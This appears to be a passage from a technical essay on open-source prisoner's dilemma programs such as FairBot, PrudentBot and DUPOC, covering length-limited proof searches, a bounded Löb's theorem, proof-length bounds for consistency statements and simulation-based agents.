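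JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's rule has the same condition, so PA proves that JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. But the condition refers to FairBot's code, so JustBot's move doesn't depend on how X would treat JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact text, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else will score 3 against JustBot, because JustBot will cooperate while the program defects.

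That program compares texts, so it isn't a modal agent. A modal agent must treat JustBot and FairBot the same way, because the two provably behave alike. Any modal agent that cooperates with FairBot therefore gets a payoff of only 2 against JustBot. Every theory that contains PA also proves that JustBot and FairBot behave alike, so a stronger theory can't help a modal agent tell them apart.

### What it could mean for a program to be optimal

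Under the most demanding definition, an optimal program does at least as well against each opponent as any other program would. No program X meets this standard, because someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Restricting the competition to modal agents doesn't help, since opponents like TrollBot can still reward a rival program for behaving differently from X.

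In their 2013 announcement, Barasz and colleagues consider a weaker definition, under which a program is optimal if it makes the right decision in every match, even if other programs punish it for those decisions. Under this definition, PrudentBot can be right to defect against DefectBot even though TrollBot punishes it for doing so. But the definition still fails for modal agents. The right moves against JustBot and FairBot differ, and no modal agent can make both. A given modal agent also can't distinguish WaitFairBot from WaitDefectBot if they wait long enough.

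So a claim that PrudentBot is optimal has to specify the opponents. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents a designer might expect to meet, which either ignore their opponents, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or respond to them sensibly, like FairBot. This excludes JustBot and TrollBot. Their judgement about which programs people would write is reasonable, but it isn't a theorem. The paper leaves open whether there is a natural, nontrivial definition of optimality that some modal agent meets.

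Programs could instead reason about all possible opponents at once. Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent is unexploitable. Suppose it uses PA for the first proof and ZFC for the second. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and therefore that FairBot is unexploitable, so the program cooperates with FairBot by the usual Löbian argument. It cooperates with itself for the same reasons. But ZFC proves that JustBot is exploitable, so the program defects against it. JustBot still cooperates, because the program cooperates with FairBot.

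This program gets 3 from JustBot, and no modal agent that cooperates with FairBot can do that. It also gets 3 from CooperateBot without testing any opponent against DefectBot. But it gets only 1 from WaitFairBot(0), the weakest of the WaitFairBots, because it still relies on PA to prove that its opponent cooperates.

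## Replacing stronger theories by longer searches

A real program can only search for proofs up to some number of characters long. If such a search fails, PA can prove that it fails by checking every string up to that length, so a designer might use PA for both of PrudentBot's tests and make the second search longer instead of using PA+1. In the 2013 discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one reply described short and long searches in a single theory as a hierarchy similar to the tower of theories.

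### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the length-limited FairBot DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do, about 95% expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

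The reason is a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Suppose the theory proves the following for every k:

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)

Then there is a threshold such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above it. The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths:

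1. Choose a limit g(k) well below f(k), and construct a sentence ψ(k) that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The theory can check it, so the theory also proves that the proof exists. Together these give a proof of p(k), which fits within f(k) characters if k is large. By assumption, p(k) is then true.
3. Step 2 shows that ψ(k) is true for every large k. It is one general argument, so its length doesn't depend on k.
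4. Applying the argument to a particular k only requires writing k down, which takes about log k characters. For large k, this gives a proof of ψ(k) within g(k) characters.
5. By the meaning of ψ(k), p(k) follows.

For two copies of DUPOC(k), let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so the assumption holds.

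The proof system must be able to describe every computable function, write k in about log k characters, and introduce abbreviations. If checking a proof of n characters inside the theory takes E(n) characters, step 2 also requires that f(k) eventually exceed E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. Critch and colleagues assume that E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expects for systems designed to be easy to check. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a theorem that E(n) is at most polynomial. That is enough for DUPOC, because any power of log k grows more slowly than k.

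Critch's theorem also covers FairBots with different code and different limits. A FairBot's code contains its limit n, so any proof about it has to mention n, and an opponent with a much smaller limit might not have room for the proof. Critch therefore lets each program search further when its opponent's code is longer. If checking is linear, this allowance needs to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits are above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold, and Levine lists calculating it for a specific proof system as an open problem. He suggests starting with a weak system and two explicit programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

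Critch and colleagues also define a mirror image of DUPOC called CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. Although CUPOD(k) never exploits anyone, two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, as their unlimited counterparts do. When k is small, CUPOD(k) is easy to exploit. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters.

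### How long a proof of consistency has to be

DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. PA has a short proof that DefectBot defects, so if the search succeeded, PA would have a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k characters. PA can therefore prove that DUPOC(k) defects if it can prove that no proof of a contradiction of about that length exists. Let Con(N) be the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most N characters. How long a search PrudentBot's second test needs depends on how long a proof of Con(N) has to be.

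The 2013 reply also claimed that any PA proof of "X has no proof shorter than N" must have length at least N, for a reason analogous to why PA can't prove its own consistency.

The known results are weaker. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that a proof of Con(N) needs at least N^ε characters, for some ε above 0, and asked whether polynomially many would be enough. Pudlák later showed that they are. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives both bounds for PA.

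| Method of proving Con(N) | Characters needed |
|---|---|
| In PA, checking every string | Exponential in N |
| In PA, Pudlák's method | Polynomial in N |
| In PA+1 | About log N |

Pudlák's method avoids checking every string by using a definition of truth. PA can define truth for its sentences up to any given complexity, though not for all of them at once, and a proof of N characters contains only sentences of limited complexity. PA then proves that the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth, so no such proof ends in 0 = 1. The proof in PA+1 is even shorter, because it only has to substitute N into the axiom that no contradiction of any length exists.

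The lower bound comes from the sentence "I have no PA proof of at most N characters". This sentence is true, and any proof of it must be longer than N, the same bound the reply gave for consistency. It also has a short derivation from a statement of bounded consistency, but the length bounds in the two statements differ because the argument includes checking a proof inside PA. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, shows how the lower bound for consistency depends on the length of that check. If the length is linear, as Critch and colleagues assume, a proof of Con(N) needs at least N characters divided by some constant, so the reply's claim would be right up to a constant factor.

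The best lower bound Pudlák reports without that assumption is proportional to N/(log N)². It applies to a proof system with an extra rule for naming objects already proved to exist. For N = 1,000,000, the bound is about 2,500 characters if we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant.

The exact length matters in the match between DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k), which Critch and colleagues leave as an open problem. The world table quickly settles the unlimited version:

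| World | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against unlimited CUPOD | C | D | D | D |
| Unlimited CUPOD against FairBot | D | C | C | C |

FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, and Critch and colleagues conjecture the same result for the limited programs. Either program could change the result only by proving, within k characters, that the other's search of k characters fails. A few more characters would turn such a proof into a proof of consistency up to about k. If a slightly stronger form of the reply's claim were a theorem, neither program could find such a proof, and the conjecture would follow. A lower bound of k^ε on the length of a consistency proof, or even of k divided by a constant, is not enough.

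### A PrudentBot that uses only PA

Let PrudentBot(k,K) cooperate when PA proves in at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with it, and in at most K characters that the opponent defects against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests without length limits cooperates with no modal agent, but PrudentBot(k,K) can cooperate with DUPOC(k) when K is much larger than k.

By Pudlák's bound, DUPOC(k) passes the second test if K is at least a certain polynomial in k. But DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove, in k characters, that PrudentBot will cooperate, and so that PrudentBot's second search will succeed. It has no room to write out a proof that might be nearly K characters long. Fortunately, it only has to prove that such a proof exists:

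1. DUPOC(k)'s search against DefectBot either fails or finds a proof.
2. If it fails, a list of every string it tried, with a check of each one, is a PA proof that DUPOC(k) defects.
3. If it finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates, PA contains a contradiction of about k characters. In a few more characters, PA can then prove anything, including that DUPOC(k) defects.
4. Either way, PA has a proof that DUPOC(k) defects, and the proof fits within K characters if K is exponential in k.

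PA can carry out this argument for all k at once, so applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. The program's code should give K as a formula, since writing out an exponentially large number could use up the opponent's whole limit. *The Lengths of Proofs* uses the same either-or argument for unlimited searches. It shows that PA needs only about log N characters to prove that Con(N) is provable, although a proof of Con(N) itself needs at least N^ε characters. Pudlák's method constructs its shorter proofs explicitly, so formalising it in PA should reduce K from exponential to polynomial.

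Let p(k) be the statement that both programs cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters, each program has room to derive that the other cooperates. DUPOC(k) then cooperates, and so does PrudentBot, since its second search is certain to succeed. A proof of p(k) that short therefore implies p(k), which is the assumption of Critch's theorem. By the theorem, both programs cooperate for every large k.

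The same argument works for two copies of PrudentBot(k,K), because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot for the same reason DUPOC(k) does. CooperateBot fails the second test as long as PA is consistent. PrudentBot(k,K) therefore keeps PrudentBot's main properties without using PA+1.

The limits also replace the two theories in the matching rule. K must be large enough to allow a proof of consistency up to the opponent's first limit, so a PrudentBot with a fixed K rejects FairBots once that limit is too high.

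A longer search is a less convincing substitute when the opponent uses a stronger theory. For example, the opponent might be a FairBot that searches PA+1 up to j characters. To show that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA has to prove that PA+1 has no contradiction of up to about j characters. If no such contradiction exists, PA can prove this by checking every string up to that length, but the proof will be exponentially long in j.

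Pudlák conjectures that polynomial length is not enough whenever the theory being checked proves the consistency of the theory doing the checking. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) explain in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that proving this even for a theory plus its own consistency axiom would imply P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely to be easy. They also show that PA has polynomial proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus slow consistency, a theory weaker than PA+1. Pudlák shows that if polynomial proofs existed for every theory plus its own consistency axiom, they would exist at every finite level of the tower. A polynomially longer search in PA could then confirm the bounded consistency of PA+100.

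Even if K is enormous, the opponent still has to prove that it passes the second test. The either-or argument fails here, since a contradiction in PA+1 would not let PA prove everything. PA+1 has an axiom that PA is consistent, which implies that PA's results about limited searches are true. If PA+1 proved that PrudentBot's second search succeeds, it could conclude in a few more characters that PA+1 has no contradiction of up to about j characters. With linear checking, that proof takes at least j divided by a constant characters, so it may not fit within the FairBot's limit. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for its second test, the required proof would be only about log j characters long, and PA could easily prove that it exists.

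### A short search followed by a long one

ExploitBot defects if a weak theory proves that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates if only a strong theory proves it. Its limited version uses PA throughout, replacing the weak theory with a short search of w characters and the strong theory with a long search of s characters. If w is large enough, the short search finds the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so ExploitBot defects.

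A participant in the 2013 discussion proposed a closely related program, whose short search looks for a proof that the program will defect while the opponent cooperates. According to the reply, a program that waits for a search to fail must lose the cooperation of opponents that search only for short proofs. If the short search has length N, the program can never cooperate with an opponent that looks only for proofs of up to N characters.

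A direct argument supports this objection for ExploitBot, up to a constant factor. Suppose a FairBot with limit j finds a proof that ExploitBot cooperates. By checking that proof, PA can prove that the FairBot cooperates in E(j) characters plus a few more. If this fits within w, ExploitBot's short search finds such a proof and ExploitBot defects, contradicting what the FairBot proved. So if E(j) grows linearly in j, a FairBot whose limit is below about w divided by a constant always defects against ExploitBot, and ExploitBot defects too.

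But a much more patient FairBot can cooperate with ExploitBot, which is impossible when the searches are unlimited:

1. If PA is consistent, the short search fails. If it succeeded, ExploitBot would defect and the FairBot would cooperate. The FairBot would then have found a proof that ExploitBot cooperates, while a record of ExploitBot's run would prove that it defects.
2. PA can prove that the short search fails by checking every string it covers. The proof is exponential in w, so it fits within j and s if both are large enough.
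3. Once the short search has failed, ExploitBot follows the same rule as a FairBot with limit s. Apply Critch's theorem to the statement "if the short search fails, both programs cooperate". For large limits, PA proves this statement, and step 2 supplies its condition.

These arguments leave the outcome open for limits between w divided by a constant and an exponential in w.

The limited ExploitBot can therefore both exploit CooperateBot and reach mutual cooperation with a patient FairBot, which no modal agent of rank 0 can do. It responds differently to the two because CooperateBot's cooperation has a short proof, while the patient FairBot's has only long ones. An unlimited search would treat short and long proofs alike.

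Two ExploitBots with different short limits can also cooperate if their long searches are long enough to check every string that either short search covers. The obstacle for unlimited ExploitBots was that one of them couldn't prove that the other's weak search fails. With limits, that failure can be proved by checking finitely many strings, so the obstacle disappears.

PrudentBot doesn't need partners that search for so long. A FairBot needs about log K characters to prove that PrudentBot's long search succeeds, whereas with ExploitBot it has to prove that a search fails.

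### Which results carry over

According to the 2013 reply, all the modal agents have "bounded algorithmic analogues", but proving their properties is much trickier because every deduction uses up some of the limit. In 2016 Critch thought that other modal agents would inevitably have limited versions, and that perhaps all the theorems of provability logic would too. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues found it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to establish limited versions of every modal agent. They listed a limited PrudentBot as an open problem, although they thought current methods might easily produce one. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (November 2022) repeated that exactly which proofs a program searches matters more for PrudentBot than for DUPOC.

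The either-or argument supports the optimistic view for PrudentBot against FairBot, CooperateBot and copies of itself, but, as ExploitBot shows, it doesn't justify the broader claim that everything carries over. A world table records whether a search succeeds but not how long the proof is, so a designer has to check each match again once the searches have limits.

Critch and colleagues propose a more general solution, a version of provability logic that tracks the proof length needed for each box. The Haskell program that computes the outcomes of matches between modal agents could then also report how far each agent has to search.

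### What proof search costs

The simplest search tries every string in order. Critch and colleagues' sample code uses Python's 100 printable characters, so finding a proof of L characters can take about 100^L attempts. They estimate that a fully rigorous proof that DefectBot always defects would need at most a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. No computer could find a proof anywhere near that long by trying every string.

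Critch's theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs search through proofs. If both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. A participant in the 2013 discussion suggested that each designer find a proof about their own program once and include it in the source code, where opponents will see it. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a DUPOC with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer.

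Searching in a better order helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, DUPOC(k) has to try every string up to its limit before it defects. PrudentBot also has to search all the way to its limit in its second test against CooperateBot, so its designer has a strong reason to keep K small.

This gives PA+1 a practical advantage even where PA would be enough. If the opponent searches PA proofs of up to j characters, the second test has a PA+1 proof of about log j characters, so the number of strings to try grows only as a power of j. In PA the proof needs at least j^ε characters, so the number of strings grows faster than any power of j.

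### Simulating the opponent instead

Some programs don't use proofs or theories. Oesterheld describes the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The chance of cooperating without simulating prevents an endless chain of simulations. Two copies of the program cooperate after about 1/ε nested calls on average, or 100 if ε is 1%.

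The ε-grounded FairBot is easy for other programs to analyse because it does not use proofs. It defects against DefectBot because it runs DefectBot and copies its move, not because a proof search fails, so PA can prove that it defects with probability 1 − ε. The original PrudentBot would still defect against the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld changes PrudentBot's second test to require defection with probability at least θ, and shows that the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. Oesterheld also notes that PA is enough for this test. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC too, though it has to run DUPOC's whole proof search to learn its move.

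The program gives up some safety in return. DefectBot exploits it with probability ε, so the program's average payoff against DefectBot is 1 − ε instead of 1. With Critch's payoffs, a defector gets 1 + 2ε on average against the program, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/2. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a drawback of simulation. With n opponents, each call starts n(1 − ε) further calls on average. For two or more opponents and a small ε, this average exceeds 1, so the calls multiply instead of dying out. A program can avoid this by simulating only one opponent, chosen at random.

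The post tried to eliminate nested simulations by running the opponent only against CooperateBot and cooperating if the opponent did. This failed because an opponent can recognise that CooperateBot ignores its code, cooperate in that test and defect in the real match. PrudentBot is safe from this trick because its first test concerns the actual match.

Time limits can also prevent cooperation between simulators. The post gives the example of a program that simulates its opponent for one second and copies the result, or defects if the simulation hasn't finished. This program defects against an ε-grounded FairBot whenever the chain of simulations takes too long.
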